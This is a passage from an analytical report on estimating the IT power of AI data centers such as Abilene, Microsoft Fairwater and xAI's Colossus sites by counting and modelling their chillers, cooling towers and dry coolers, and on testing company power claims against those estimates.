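At Abilene, 2N is very unlikely because half the chillers would have to remove 113 MW of heat, or 2.9 MW each, again more than the catalogue value. If each chiller provides 1.68 MW, the building needs 68 of them at full load and the other ten, with about 17 MW of capacity, are spare. Some of this spare capacity is probably for days when the air is hotter than the temperature the chillers are rated for, so fewer than ten may be available to replace broken ones.

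Spare chillers look the same as the others, and they may be running too, because sharing the airflow among more fans saves energy. A fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so slowing it by 10% cuts its power by 27%. If 68 chillers can move enough air with their fans at full speed, all 78 can move the same amount at 87% speed with about a quarter less fan power. An image that shows every fan turning therefore doesn't rule out ten spare chillers.

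One spare chiller is a much smaller share of the total at Abilene than one spare tower is at Omaha, where each building has seven towers. But the chillers counted at Abilene could still include more megawatts of spare capacity than a single tower provides. Epoch AI's formula accounts for spares in the cooling overhead, so subtracting them after dividing by 1.32 would count them twice.

### The effect of a closed loop on outside evidence

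Air regulators asked for the water flow of the evaporative cooling system at Omaha, but they have no reason to do so for Abilene's closed loop, because its air-cooled chillers release no droplets. The chillers also produce none of the white vapor plumes that can show from overhead that a cooling tower is running.

The most important evidence lost with closed-loop cooling is the water record. A site with cooling towers must continually replace the water that evaporates and the water it drains to limit mineral buildup (blowdown). Grizzel explains that Oracle's closed loops need neither blowdown nor a continuous supply of make-up water. Crusoe says Abilene needs one million gallons to fill each building's loop, then about 50,000 gallons a year for maintenance.

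Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that a large site with water-cooled chillers can use more than two liters of water per kilowatt-hour. At two liters, 103 MW running all year would require about 480 million gallons, nearly 10,000 times Abilene's maintenance figure. An analyst could use a year of water bills from such a site to estimate how much electricity the servers used. Bills from a closed-loop site would be nearly useless for this. Chan puts total water use at about 910,000 gallons a year for a 200 MW Crusoe facility. Maintenance for two Abilene buildings would account for only about 100,000 gallons of that, and most of the rest probably goes to kitchens and restrooms, so the bills would depend more on the number of staff than on the number of servers.

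The outdoor equipment, however, is easier to see. Abilene has 18 fans per megawatt, about a hundred times as many as Omaha, which has 14 tower fans for each 79 MW building. The chillers also cover more ground. By the Manhattan formula, towers for a 103 MW building at Omaha's ratio of cooling to IT power would occupy about 1,050 square meters. CitriniResearch describes each Abilene chiller as much larger than a school bus. Even at a bus's 30 square meters each, 78 chillers would cover more than 2,300 square meters, not counting the gaps between them.

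Small counting errors also matter less when there are many machines. Missing one of Omaha's seven towers would lower the estimate for a building by 14%, while missing one of Abilene's 78 chillers would lower it by 1.3%.

Closed loops are becoming common at the largest sites. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that at least six of the seven US Stargate sites would use them, although they are less energy efficient. Crusoe acknowledges that closed loops cost more to maintain and more over their lifetime, but chose them to save water in a dry region.

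Without water records, it is harder to tell when a building starts operating. Abilene's chillers went in months before the servers were running. In January 2026, Epoch AI saw that Building 3 had all its cooling equipment and Building 4 had about 80%. By late March both looked complete, and a chiller count would have given 412 MW of IT power for the first four buildings. Epoch AI's April report treated all four as operational. Days later, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was running, and Epoch AI cut its estimate back to the first two buildings, according to its *Changelog*. It now dates the start of Buildings 3 and 4 to late May. One clue in the March image was that fewer cars were parked beside the new buildings than beside the two in use.

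Heat is the most direct remaining sign of activity. In early December 2025, SynMax published thermal drone images in which every cooling unit at Buildings 1 and 2 was warm. SynMax took this as proof that both buildings were fully operational, but Epoch AI dates Building 2's full operation to December 24. Both could be nearly right, because a partly filled building can spread its heat across all its chillers.

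## Microsoft Fairwater: what happens when the cooling type is misread

At Fairwater, Microsoft's AI data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook long rows of large round fans outside for cooling towers, a mistake that was also possible at Abilene. Its cooling-tower model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW, which Epoch AI judged unrealistic for a building of that size. The group later learned that the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers.

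### The size of the error

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building at 369 MW of IT power. The tower model's result was therefore too high by a factor of

1,500 ÷ 369 = 4.1.

Epoch AI does not say whether the 1.5 GW meant IT power or total facility power. If it meant total facility power, the error would be a factor of 3.4, because the building's total would be 443 MW at the hyperscaler default PUE of 1.2.

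Published figures come close to reproducing the false result. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) gives the number of fans as 172 and their size as 20 feet, or 6.1 meters. At Omaha, a tower fan 5.5 meters across corresponded to about 7.5 MW of cooling. If capacity is proportional to fan area, the calculation for Fairwater is

7.5 MW × (6.1 ÷ 5.5)² = 9.2 MW per fan

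9.2 MW × 172 = about 1,590 MW of cooling.

Dividing by Omaha's cooling overhead of 1.33 gives about 1,190 MW of IT power, and multiplying that by 1.2 gives 1,430 MW for the whole facility. The 1.5 GW figure was therefore probably total facility power or cooling capacity, so the estimate was more likely off by a factor of between three and four than by a factor of 4.1. Even a factor of three is outside the model's widest error range, which is a factor of two in either direction.

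It is unclear how long the error affected published estimates. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW for four buildings, an average of 825 MW each. The group called its figures for this site more speculative than its others, but did not say whether it had corrected the cooling type by then.

The current 369 MW figure for the Wisconsin site does not show that a corrected fan count gives an accurate power estimate, because Epoch AI does not list its cooling model among the sources for the site's timeline. Those sources are satellite images, company disclosures, regulatory filings and information about chips. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* does list the cooling model, along with drone images, for a sister site in Georgia.

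### What the visible parts do

Microsoft's 2025 account describes three large buildings. Water circulates in a closed loop to cool the AI servers, supported by what the company calls the second largest water-cooled chiller plant in the world. Pipes carry the hot water to cooling "fins" on each side of the data center, where 172 fans cool it before it returns.

By this description, the fins are rows of dry coolers. An air-cooled condenser has refrigerant flowing through its coils instead of water, but this matters little for a fan count because both machines release heat by warming dry air. However, the dry coolers described earlier have many small fans, while Fairwater's fans are larger than the tower fans at Omaha.

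On a hot day, the chillers have to supply any water that must be colder than the outdoor air. The fins then release heat from both the servers and the chillers' compressors. Wisconsin Public Radio quotes a company statement that the water circulates between the servers and the chillers. The chillers are probably in the third building, because SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026) identifies only two completed data halls.

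This system serves over 90% of the site's capacity. The remaining servers are cooled with outdoor air. A Microsoft (2025) fact sheet says they switch to evaporative cooling above 85 °F (29.4 °C), which happens less than 5% of the year. SynMax found that the longer of the two halls has cooling units on its sides and no large fan array. It is probably the hall for storage and general computing that Microsoft describes as five football fields long. Counting only the large fans would miss this hall. If the hall accounts for 10% of the 369 MW, the count would miss 37 MW.

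### Heat removed by wet and dry air

An analyst can calculate how much more heat a cubic meter of air carries away when water evaporates into it. For example, at 32 °C and 50% relative humidity, each cubic meter of outdoor air contains about 17 g of water vapor and could hold about 34 g.

Suppose also that water enters the tower at 35 °C and leaves at 29 °C, as in the standard rating. The air typically leaves saturated, at a temperature near the middle of that range, or 32 °C. It is no warmer than when it entered, but each cubic meter has gained about 17 g of vapor. Evaporating a gram of water takes about 2.4 kJ, so the heat removed is

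17 g × 2.4 kJ per g = 41 kJ per cubic meter.

A dry cooler can only warm the air, which takes about 1.17 kJ per cubic meter for each degree. If the air leaves at 42 °C, the heat removed is

10 °C × 1.17 kJ per °C = 12 kJ per cubic meter.

The tower therefore removes about 3.5 times as much heat with the same airflow. This ratio assumes that the dry cooler's air warms by 10 °C, which requires water hotter than 42 °C. If the dry cooler received the tower's 35 °C water, its air could warm by at most 3 °C and would remove less than a tenth as much heat as the tower's air.

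The same physics can roughly test any power figure for Fairwater. At Omaha, 7.5 MW per fan and 41 kJ per cubic meter imply an airflow of about 183 cubic meters per second, or a speed of 7.7 meters per second through the fan. At that speed, one of Fairwater's fans would move 225 cubic meters per second and remove 0.26 MW for each degree the air warms. The table applies this calculation to three power figures, using a cooling overhead of 1.33 and treating each figure as IT power. The lowest figure comes from an industry database that SynMax cites.

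| Figure for Fairwater | IT power | Cooling per fan | Required rise in air temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry database, main hall | 72 MW | 0.6 MW | 2 °C |
| Epoch AI's current estimate | 369 MW | 2.9 MW | 11 °C |
| Cooling-tower model | 1,500 MW | 11.6 MW | 44 °C |

If dry coolers supported 1,500 MW, the air would leave them at 76 °C on a 32 °C afternoon, and the water would have to be hotter still. At 72 MW, the fans would be far larger than the site needs. A load of 369 MW is plausible, but the test cannot confirm it precisely because each degree the air warms corresponds to about 34 MW of IT power. A rise between 6 and 20 °C would therefore give 200 to 680 MW. The air may also move more slowly through a dry cooler than through a tower. At half the speed, 369 MW would require a rise of 22 °C, which is still possible if the water is hot enough, while 1,500 MW would require a rise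 of 88 °C.

### Clues to the cooling type

Some of the usual signs of a cooling tower are misleading at Fairwater. Its fins also have the large round openings that the Federation of American Scientists lists, and a large dry cooler can have water pipes too.

The shape of the unit is more helpful if the image is sharp enough. A cooling tower's fan usually sits in a solid deck above the wet fill, while a dry cooler's radiator coils may be visible around its fans. In drone images from August 2026, SynMax could see coil surfaces around and between Fairwater's fans. In infrared, parts of these surfaces and some of their supply pipes were warmer than the fans.

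From the ground, an analyst can look for the basin that collects water at the bottom of an open cooling tower. EVAPCO, a manufacturer, says that towers standing idle in freezing weather need basin heaters, a recirculation system or a design that drains the water. Cold winters therefore make dry cooling more attractive, but climate is weak evidence of the cooling type, since Google uses towers in Nebraska. EVAPCO also describes closed-circuit coolers that can turn off their water sprays in cool weather. An analyst who saw one running dry in winter could mistake it for a dry cooler and underestimate its summer capacity.

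White vapor above the fans, as in an aerial photograph of data center cooling towers published by Georgia Tech, rules out dry coolers. The absence of vapor is weaker evidence, because vapor may be invisible in warm, dry air and idle towers produce none. Epoch AI dates the start of operations at Fairwater's first building to April 2026, so Epoch's images from September 2025 and January 2026 could not have settled which type of cooling it uses, since even cooling towers might have shown no vapor then.

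Water records distinguish the cooling types most clearly. The fact-checking outlet Gigafact (2026) reports that the city of Racine, which supplies the water, projected that the first facility would use 2.81 million gallons in 2026. At the earlier figure of two liters per kilowatt-hour for water-cooled chillers with towers, running at 369 MW all year would require about 1.7 billion gallons, roughly 600 times as much. Microsoft projects that the completed site will use 8.44 million gallons a year, according to the Daily Reporter (2026). About 6 million of that would return to the municipal system, and the company would replace the water in its closed loop about every six years.

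The same records could mislead an analyst who saw only the peak. Wisconsin Public Radio reports projected use of about 15,000 gallons on an average day but 468,000 on the hottest days, when the air-cooled servers need evaporative cooling. Even this peak, for Microsoft's Mount Pleasant data centers combined, is only about a tenth of what cooling towers for 369 MW would use in a day. The records were also hard to get, as Racine released its projections only after an environmental group sued.

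The simplest evidence was Microsoft's own September 2025 account, which included an aerial photograph of the cooling system and gave the number and size of the fans. Epoch AI does not say whether this is how it discovered the error. Such disclosures can resolve an ambiguous image, but only if the company is willing to publish them.

Sound can show that the fans are running, but not what kind of machine they serve. In spring 2026, people living north of the site complained of a hum, which Microsoft's *Update on our investigation of humming sound at our Mount Pleasant datacenter* (2026) traced to cooling fans running at high speed. The company said it would limit the fans' speed mechanically. If those limits also apply on hot days, the fans can remove less heat than their size suggests.

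### Checking against the building's size

Epoch AI has not published the comparison with building size that made it doubt the 1.5 GW estimate, but Microsoft's figures are enough for a rough version. The three buildings have 1.2 million square feet of roof, or about 111,000 square meters. At 1.5 GW, that would be about 13 kW per square meter, compared with 3.3 kW at 369 MW.

The higher density might be physically possible. At 120 kW per rack, 1.5 GW would supply 12,500 racks, and the buildings have nearly nine square meters of roof for each. Microsoft also arranges the AI racks on two floors. Some of the space has to hold chillers, electrical equipment and storage, but the racks might still fit. The estimate was unrealistic mainly in comparison with other data centers, and that standard will change as racks become denser.

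The check worked because the error was so large. It would probably miss a 50% error, and could miss even a fourfold one if the building were four times as large or mostly empty.

Comparing the false estimate of 1.5 GW with grid plans would have made it seem more credible. Epoch AI notes that MISO, the region's grid operator, was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant in 2026. That is within 2% of the model's estimate, but it covers Microsoft's load in the area, while the estimate was for one building.

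Building size is even less useful for catching the opposite mistake. If an analyst mistook Omaha's cooling towers for dry coolers and the ratio of 3.5 applied, the estimate for each building would fall from 79 MW to about 23 MW. The building's size wouldn't rule out the lower estimate, because a company can leave a hall partly empty or fill it with ordinary servers that use less power.

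## Colossus 1 and 2: testing a company's claim by counting chillers

Elon Musk said that Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by his AI company xAI, had reached one gigawatt (1 GW, or 1,000 MW). In January 2026, Epoch AI disputed this claim because it estimated the site's cooling capacity at about a third of that.

### The counts and the claim

xAI bought a warehouse of one million square feet for the project in March 2025. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, counted 119 air-cooled chillers there by August 22 and put their capacity at roughly 200 MW, or about 1.7 MW each. They judged this enough for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists 121 chillers on September 8 and also gives 200 MW.

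On January 17, 2026, Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational, called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and said it would grow to 1.5 GW in April. Two days later, Epoch AI replied that the site was operating but lacked the cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell chips (the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200 and GB300) at full power, "even in winter conditions". Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1 GW in May. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), a repost of a Tom's Hardware article, puts the cooling capacity at 350 MW.

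The article includes no reply from xAI. It mentions an answer from the company's chatbot, Grok, that the launch might be phased, but a chatbot's output is not evidence about the site. SpaceX's later filings with the US securities regulator are more useful because they give the size of each group of chips.

The table combines the two groups' observations with the IT power that Epoch AI now assigns to each date.

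| Date | Evidence | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| August 22, 2025 | 119 chillers, about 200 MW of cooling | None given |
| September 8, 2025 | 121 chillers | None given |
| October 19, 2025 | First cluster running | 239 MW |
| January 13, 2026 | More chillers, and a first array of large fans almost complete | 239 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | First array working, second about half built | 490 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW of IT power | 946 MW |
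| Late November 2026 | Newest database figure | 1,246 MW |

The IT power figures up to June match SpaceX's own numbers. As Epoch AI quotes the filing, the first cluster has about 110,000 GB200 chips and 210 MW of "compute power", and the second has 110,000 GB300 chips and 220 MW. The next phase adds at least 220,000 chips and over 400 MW. Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the AI servers alone, so it has to add its usual 14% for other IT equipment:

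210 MW × 1.14 = 239 MW

(210 + 220) MW × 1.14 = 490 MW

(210 + 220 + 400) MW × 1.14 = 946 MW.

The images mainly help to date each step, so a match between this timeline and the company's figures doesn't independently confirm how much power the chips use.

Epoch AI still gave 946 MW when it updated the site's page in August and in its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* on November 6. It has since raised the figure to 1,246 MW in its database overview. A new building at Colossus 2, nicknamed MiniHard, may explain much of the increase. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that it took only about five months to build.

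### A ceiling on power

A chiller count gives an upper limit on the servers' power, and they may be using much less. In August 2025, Colossus 2 had enough chillers for about 200 MW, but Epoch AI dates the first cluster's start to around October 19. An analyst who treated the chiller count as actual power use during those two months would have greatly overestimated how much computing the site was doing. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give a similar warning about their own chart, which shows when buildings are ready, not when the chips inside them start running.

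A chiller count is thus better for disproving a high claim than for confirming one. If a company says that a site uses 1 GW but the cooling can handle only 350 MW, the claim is wrong unless the cooling estimate is far off. Enough cooling for 1 GW wouldn't confirm the claim, because the halls might still be half empty.

The ceiling is an estimate and can be too low. With Masanet's 10% allowance for electrical losses, the first cluster's 239 MW of IT power produces about 263 MW of heat, nearly a third more than the 200 MW of cooling that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculated. Either xAI added chillers between September and October, or each chiller can remove closer to 2.2 MW of heat than 1.7 MW. If each can remove 2.2 MW and Abilene's chillers are similar, the earlier estimate of an Abilene building's IT power would rise from 99 MW to about 128 MW, well above the 103 MW the companies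 report.

How far the January claim exceeded the ceiling depends on what "1 GW" meant. The next table uses a peak PUE of 1.4 and about 2.09 kW of IT power per chip. It adds the 10% for electrical losses to the heat but assumes no spare machines, which favors the company.

| Meaning of the claim | IT power | Heat to remove | Multiple of 350 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW of total facility power | 714 MW | 786 MW | 2.2 |
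| 1 GW of IT power | 1,000 MW | 1,100 MW | 3.1 |
| 550,000 chips at full power | 1,150 MW | 1,260 MW | 3.6 |

### How much more the equipment can do in winter

Memphis averages about 5 °C in January, so the chillers at Colossus 2 could remove more heat than a rating for a 35 °C day suggests.

The condenser coils benefit most from cold weather. The heat they release is roughly proportional to how much hotter they are than the air. A condenser at 50 °C is 15 °C hotter than the air on a 35 °C day and 45 °C hotter on a 5 °C day, so it could release three times as much heat on the colder day.

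But the rest of the chiller can't supply the condenser with three times as much heat. At a given speed, the compressor moves roughly the same mass of refrigerant in any weather, so the gain comes mainly from how much heat each kilogram absorbs. Consider R-134a, a common refrigerant, boiling at 10 °C. If the condenser is at 50 °C, each kilogram absorbs about 133 kJ from the water. If winter air lets the condenser run at 20 °C, the liquid refrigerant starts out colder and each kilogram absorbs about 177 kJ. The chiller's capacity rises by

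177 ÷ 133 = 1.33.

At that rate, 350 MW of chillers could remove about 466 MW of heat. The real gain may be smaller, because many chillers keep the condenser warmer in winter to maintain enough pressure to push refrigerant through the expansion valve.

Dry coolers gain more because no compressor limits them. With the same pumps and fans, the heat they remove is roughly proportional to the temperature difference between the incoming water and the outdoor air. If water returns from the chips at 55 °C, this difference is 20 °C on the hot day and 50 °C on the cold one, so capacity rises by a factor of 2.5.

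This matters at Colossus 2 because Epoch AI identifies the large fans in the January image as dry cooling. Suppose that everything xAI had added since the 200 MW count was dry coolers, and that all of them were already working. The winter capacity would be

200 MW × 1.33 + 150 MW × 2.5 = 641 MW.

As noted for Google Omaha, the cooling model's estimates could also be too low by up to a factor of two, which would allow 700 MW. The table converts each of these capacities to power, again assuming no spare machines. Its last column shows how much of the 650 MW gap between the cooling estimate and 1 GW the extra capacity would fill.

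| Assumption for January | Cooling | IT power | Total facility power | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated capacity | 350 MW | 318 MW | 445 MW | 0% |
| All chillers, 33% more each | 466 MW | 423 MW | 592 MW | 18% |
| 150 MW of it dry coolers | 641 MW | 583 MW | 816 MW | 45% |
| Twice the estimate | 700 MW | 636 MW | 891 MW | 54% |

None of these cases reaches 1 GW, even of total facility power, but a combination of errors could. If the 350 MW was also too low by a factor of 1.4, the edge of Epoch AI's 80% range, the dry-cooler case would give about 900 MW of cooling, more than the 786 MW needed for 1 GW of total facility power. The cooling estimate alone therefore makes that much facility power very unlikely but can't rule it out. It is much stronger evidence against 1 GW of IT power, or 550,000 chips at full power, since both would need at least 1,100 MW of cooling.

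### Fan speed, hidden coolers and the meaning of a gigawatt

An image doesn't show how fast the fans can turn, and a chiller rated with slow, quiet fans has some spare capacity. But faster fans can't plausibly raise capacity by a factor of 2.2. Fan power rises with the cube of speed, so moving 2.2 times as much air through the same fans would take about 11 times the power. In winter, the extra air would also add little to a chiller's capacity, because the compressor limits it more than the coils do.

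The analysts may also have missed temporary cooling, such as rented units on trailers. This is a reasonable concern at Colossus 2. Epoch AI projects that the fixed equipment will provide about 1,390 MW of cooling in early 2027, and says the site would need mobile coolers as well to support 1.5 GW of IT power. But filling the 436 MW shortfall in January 2026 would have taken about 260 more chillers of the average size that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated. That is more than twice as many as anyone had counted in September, and they would have needed a lot of open ground near the building.

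New equipment might also have arrived after the last image. The last image in Epoch AI's timeline before the dispute is from January 13, four days before Musk's post. IT power at the site grew by 707 MW over the next 153 days, or 4.6 MW a day on average. At that pace, four days would add less than 20 MW, but three months would add more than 400 MW, so a count at a fast-growing site is useful only if the image is recent.

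Musk may have meant something other than power in use. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the document a company files before selling shares to the public, defines "gigawatt-scale" infrastructure as anything designed to generate, transmit or consume about a gigawatt or more. A site can meet this definition by its design alone, so counting chillers could not disprove the claim. Musk's post is harder to read that way, because it described the supercomputer as operational and the step to 1.5 GW as an upgrade.

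It is also unclear whether the power supply had reached 1 GW. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found about 460 MW of gas turbines in operation or under construction for the site, and the turbine supplier did not expect to provide xAI with more than 1.1 GW until the second quarter of 2027.

The "training cluster" could also have included Colossus 1, xAI's older Memphis site. SpaceX describes the Colossus 2 data centers as part of a gigawatt-scale cluster, which is consistent with this reading. Epoch AI estimates that in January 2026 Colossus 2 had 239 MW of IT power and Colossus 1 had 340 MW. Together they make 579 MW, or about 811 MW of total facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. That is still about a fifth short of a gigawatt, and no other reading comes closer without assuming a large error in the estimates.

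### Whether later evidence supported the estimate

The best evidence against the January claim is SpaceX's own amended filing of June 1, 2026, in which the company wrote that Colossus 1 and 2 together provided about 1.0 GW of compute power. Epoch AI's figure of 340 MW for Colossus 1 corresponds to about 300 MW of server power, which leaves roughly 700 MW for Colossus 2, more than four months after Musk's post.

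The cluster sizes in the filings are also strong evidence that Colossus 2 had not reached 1 GW in January, since a company preparing to sell shares has little reason to understate its capacity. The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* describes the last 220,000 GB300 chips in the filings as planned, so they could hardly have been running in January. Even if both earlier clusters had been running by then, Colossus 2 would have had 220,000 Blackwell chips, not 550,000. Those chips would have used 490 MW of IT power, and the whole facility about 686 MW.

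The chillers are weaker evidence that 350 MW was accurate. Dividing 350 MW of cooling by the overhead of 1.32 from the 100 MW example gives 265 MW of IT power, which is within 11% of the 239 MW that Epoch AI now gives for January. But Epoch AI dates the second cluster to April partly because of the cooling equipment it saw, so the two figures aren't independent. If that cluster had started in January, the site would have needed about 540 MW of cooling. The 350 MW estimate would then be wrong, but Epoch AI's conclusion would still hold.

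The May forecast was about right if it referred to total facility power, which rose from about 690 MW in early April to 1,320 MW in mid-June, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2's IT power passed 1 GW only in November, and it was not the first site to reach that level. Epoch AI's November 6 ranking already listed Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic, at 1,037 MW. New Carlisle also had more computing capacity at the time of Musk's post. Epoch AI's table of record holders lists it at about 470,000 H100-equivalents from late December 2025, compared with 278,000 at Colossus 2.

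Epoch AI's June estimate shows how easily an upper limit on a site's power can be mistaken for a measurement. The group calculated that the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the power supply about 900 MW. It took this as confirmation that SpaceX had completed the planned expansion, and assigned the site 946 MW. That is only 11% above the cooling figure, well within the model's usual error. The greater weakness is that finished cooling shows the new chips could run, but is weak evidence that SpaceX had installed them.

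SpaceX later published a figure that gives some support to Epoch AI's estimates. According to The Decoder, the company's second-quarter report put its total capacity at 1.4 GW. Epoch AI's figures for the two Colossus sites add up to 1,286 MW of IT power, about 8% less, though the article doesn't specify whether the 1.4 GW is also IT power.

Actual consumption is lower still. Epoch AI considers 60–80% of capacity typical, so a site with 946 MW of IT power would use 570–760 MW on average. Even at the newest figure of 1,246 MW, the average would be 750–1,000 MW.

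### Colossus 1's mixed equipment

The cooling estimate for Colossus 1, a former Electrolux factory, was too wide to test the company's figures. The Federation of American Scientists examined an image from October 19, 2025 that shows both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, a combination it calls unique. It reports that Epoch AI's calculations gave a range of about 200 to 500 MW, which includes the expected capacity of 300 MW.

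This range is so wide that it is consistent with almost any plausible figure for the site. Its geometric midpoint is 316 MW, and each end is a factor of 1.6 away. The expected 300 MW is the power the local utility planned to deliver through three substations, so it excludes the site's own gas turbines. When Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 in May 2026, it cited more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Epoch AI's own estimate is 340 MW of IT power, or 476 MW for the whole facility at a peak PUE of 1.4. All of these power figures fall inside the range. The cooling estimate could not have revealed it if Musk had overstated the capacity of Colossus 1 by a third.

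When a site has both cooling towers and chillers, an analyst has to use a separate formula for each, add the results, which each have their own error, and decide whether the two sets of equipment work together or one is replacing the other.

At Colossus 1, xAI was replacing the chillers with the towers. Epoch AI's timeline shows that by September 17, 2025, xAI had removed some of the chillers and was adding large towers. Construction was still visible next to the towers in the October image. By February 11, 2026, xAI had disconnected or removed every chiller. A total for all the machines in October would therefore have included chillers that were being phased out and towers that may not have been working yet.

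Epoch AI lowered its estimate of IT power from 340 MW to 268 MW for September and October, then restored it to 340 MW from November 7, when it expected the third substation to be supplying power. The chips may have stayed in the building throughout, since the company had no obvious reason to take them out for two months. A drop in cooling capacity limits how many chips can run at once, but it doesn't show that any were removed.

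Portable chillers also make it harder to add up capacity across several sites. Colossus 2 was gaining chillers in the same months that Colossus 1 was losing them. If xAI moved some of them across Memphis, a total based on a September image of Colossus 1 and a January image of Colossus 2 would count the same machines twice.

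## Nvidia's Vera Rubin: warm-water cooling that can do without chillers

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced at CES on January 5, 2026, that the company's next AI system, Vera Rubin, could be cooled with water at 45 °C. Gray (2026), in *Nvidia’s Vera Rubin Has Chilling Effect on HVAC Industry*, quotes him as saying, "With 45°C, no water chillers are necessary for data centers." If data centers give up chillers, analysts will mostly count dry coolers, whose capacity depends heavily on the temperature of the liquid inside them.

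Bloomberg's *Data-Center Cooling Stocks Sink After Nvidia CEO’s CES Talk* (2026) reports that shares in two makers of cooling systems fell the day after the remark, Johnson Controls by 6.2% and Modine by 7.5%. The Star's *Data center cooling-related stocks drop after Nvidia CEO Huang's comments* (2026) reports that analysts at Barclays called Nvidia's comments "rather dramatic at first glance" but advised against taking them lightly.

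### What changes at the rack

Later documents confirm the temperature. Data Centre Review's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and AVEVA unveil AI data centre design tools* (2026) describes a design for Vera Rubin racks in which the loop that serves the chips supplies liquid at 45 °C. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* gives 45 °C as an upper limit, so operators may run the racks on colder liquid. According to the same source, the liquid leaves the chips at roughly 55 °C.

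The water temperature changed less than the market's reaction suggested. According to Fierce Network's *Supercomputers can stay chill with hot water says Nvidia*, Huang said in the same speech that Vera Rubin uses twice the power of Grace Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200, but takes water at the same temperature. Suppliers give different figures for the older limit. Haddon (2026), in *What does NVIDIA Rubin really mean for data centre cooling?*, quotes the head of one liquid-cooling company, LiquidStack, as saying that Blackwell used water of up to 40 °C, while the technology chief of another, DCX, said GB200 installations were built for 44 °C. TechRadar points out that IBM cooled a prototype supercomputer in Zurich with 60 °C liquid 16 years before Nvidia's announcement.

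The racks differ more in how much heat they release into the hall's air. In a GB200 rack, cold plates cool the processors, while fans cool the networking and storage parts, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware*. For the similar GB300 rack, Lenovo lists 18 kW of heat to air and 118 kW to liquid, so air takes 13% of the heat. Another Lenovo document gives about 10%. Vera Rubin servers have no fans, and NVIDIA says liquid cools every chip and networking component.

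Air cooling needs colder water than a dry cooler can supply on a summer day. *High-Efficiency Cooling for the 1 GW AI Factory*, a design by the large chiller manufacturer Trane for a site in Albuquerque, New Mexico, specifies 22 °C water for the coils that cool the air. In a hall with 100 MW of GB300 racks, 10–13 MW of heat would therefore still need chillers in most climates, however warm the liquid that cools the chips is.

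A Vera Rubin hall may still need some chillers, because it also contains equipment outside the AI racks. Trane allows for about 6% of the heat to go to air. Climate Control News' *60MW cooling blueprint* (2026) describes a Vera Rubin design by Daikin Applied, another manufacturer, that allows 8%. A 100 MW hall with Daikin's split would need chillers for about 8 MW of heat, even if dry coolers handled the rest. From above, a nearly chiller-free site may therefore have a few chillers beside long rows of dry coolers.

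### Why a dry cooler's capacity depends on temperature

The estimate of Colossus 2's winter capacity treated a dry cooler's heat output as roughly proportional to the difference between the temperatures of the incoming liquid and the outdoor air. This holds because, at fixed flow rates, the air warms by a fixed fraction of that difference. The formula is

heat = *k* × (temperature of returning liquid − temperature of outdoor air),

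where *k* depends on the size of the coils and the two flow rates. Suppose that a unit rejects 2 MW when the liquid returns at 55 °C and the air is at 35 °C. Its *k* is 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1 MW per degree. If the liquid returns at 40 °C instead, the same unit rejects

0.1 × (40 − 35) = 0.5 MW,

a quarter as much. The 132 MW of cooling for the earlier 100 MW hall would take 66 units in the first case and 264 in the second.

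The units would look identical in an image, and none of the visible features that Epoch AI's cooling model uses shows the liquid's temperature. Manufacturers' figures don't resolve this either. Baltimore Aircoil's *Dry and adiabatic cooling products* lists models from 120 to 1,620 kW, while Trane assumes more than 5 MW per dry cooler. Supermicro sells dry coolers with capacities of 1 MW and up, but its datasheet doesn't give the temperatures at which they reach that capacity.

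The temperature at the chips may be the wrong one to use for the dry cooler, which often receives liquid from a different loop. The building's water has to be cooler than the chips' liquid to take up its heat in the coolant distribution unit. Trane rates its distribution unit to supply 45 °C liquid to the chips with building water at up to 41 °C. If the building's water also warms by 10 °C, it returns to the dry cooler at 51 °C instead of 55 °C, and a dry cooler with the same *k* rejects 1.6 MW instead of 2 MW.

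Chillers can make the water reaching the dry coolers hotter than the liquid leaving the chips. In Trane's Albuquerque design, the chips receive liquid at 30 °C and return it at 40 °C, but water-cooled chillers then raise the temperature, so the dry coolers receive water at 53.3 °C. On a 35 °C day, that water is 18.3 °C hotter than the air. An analyst who used the chips' 40 °C would assume a difference of only 5 °C and underestimate the heat each dry cooler rejects by a factor of 3.7.

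The table applies these temperatures to 66 identical dry coolers. The cooling overhead is 1.32, as before, except at the site with chillers. There it is 1.52, because the flow rates in Trane's design imply that the dry coolers must reject about 15% more heat than the chillers remove from the hall.

| Arrangement, with air at 35 °C | Liquid entering the dry coolers | Heat per unit | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
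| 45 °C coolant, no heat exchanger | 55 °C | 2.0 MW | 100 MW |
| 45 °C coolant, with heat exchanger | 51 °C | 1.6 MW | 80 MW |
| 30 °C coolant, chillers indoors | 53.3 °C | 1.83 MW | 80 MW |
| Cooler water, no chillers | 40 °C | 0.5 MW | 25 MW |

The second and third sites have almost the same IT power, although only one has chillers. Hidden chillers may therefore add little error to an estimate of IT power, provided the analyst knows the temperature of the water reaching the dry coolers. The last site is realistic only if its servers can accept water a few degrees warmer than the outdoor air.

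### When the compressors can stop
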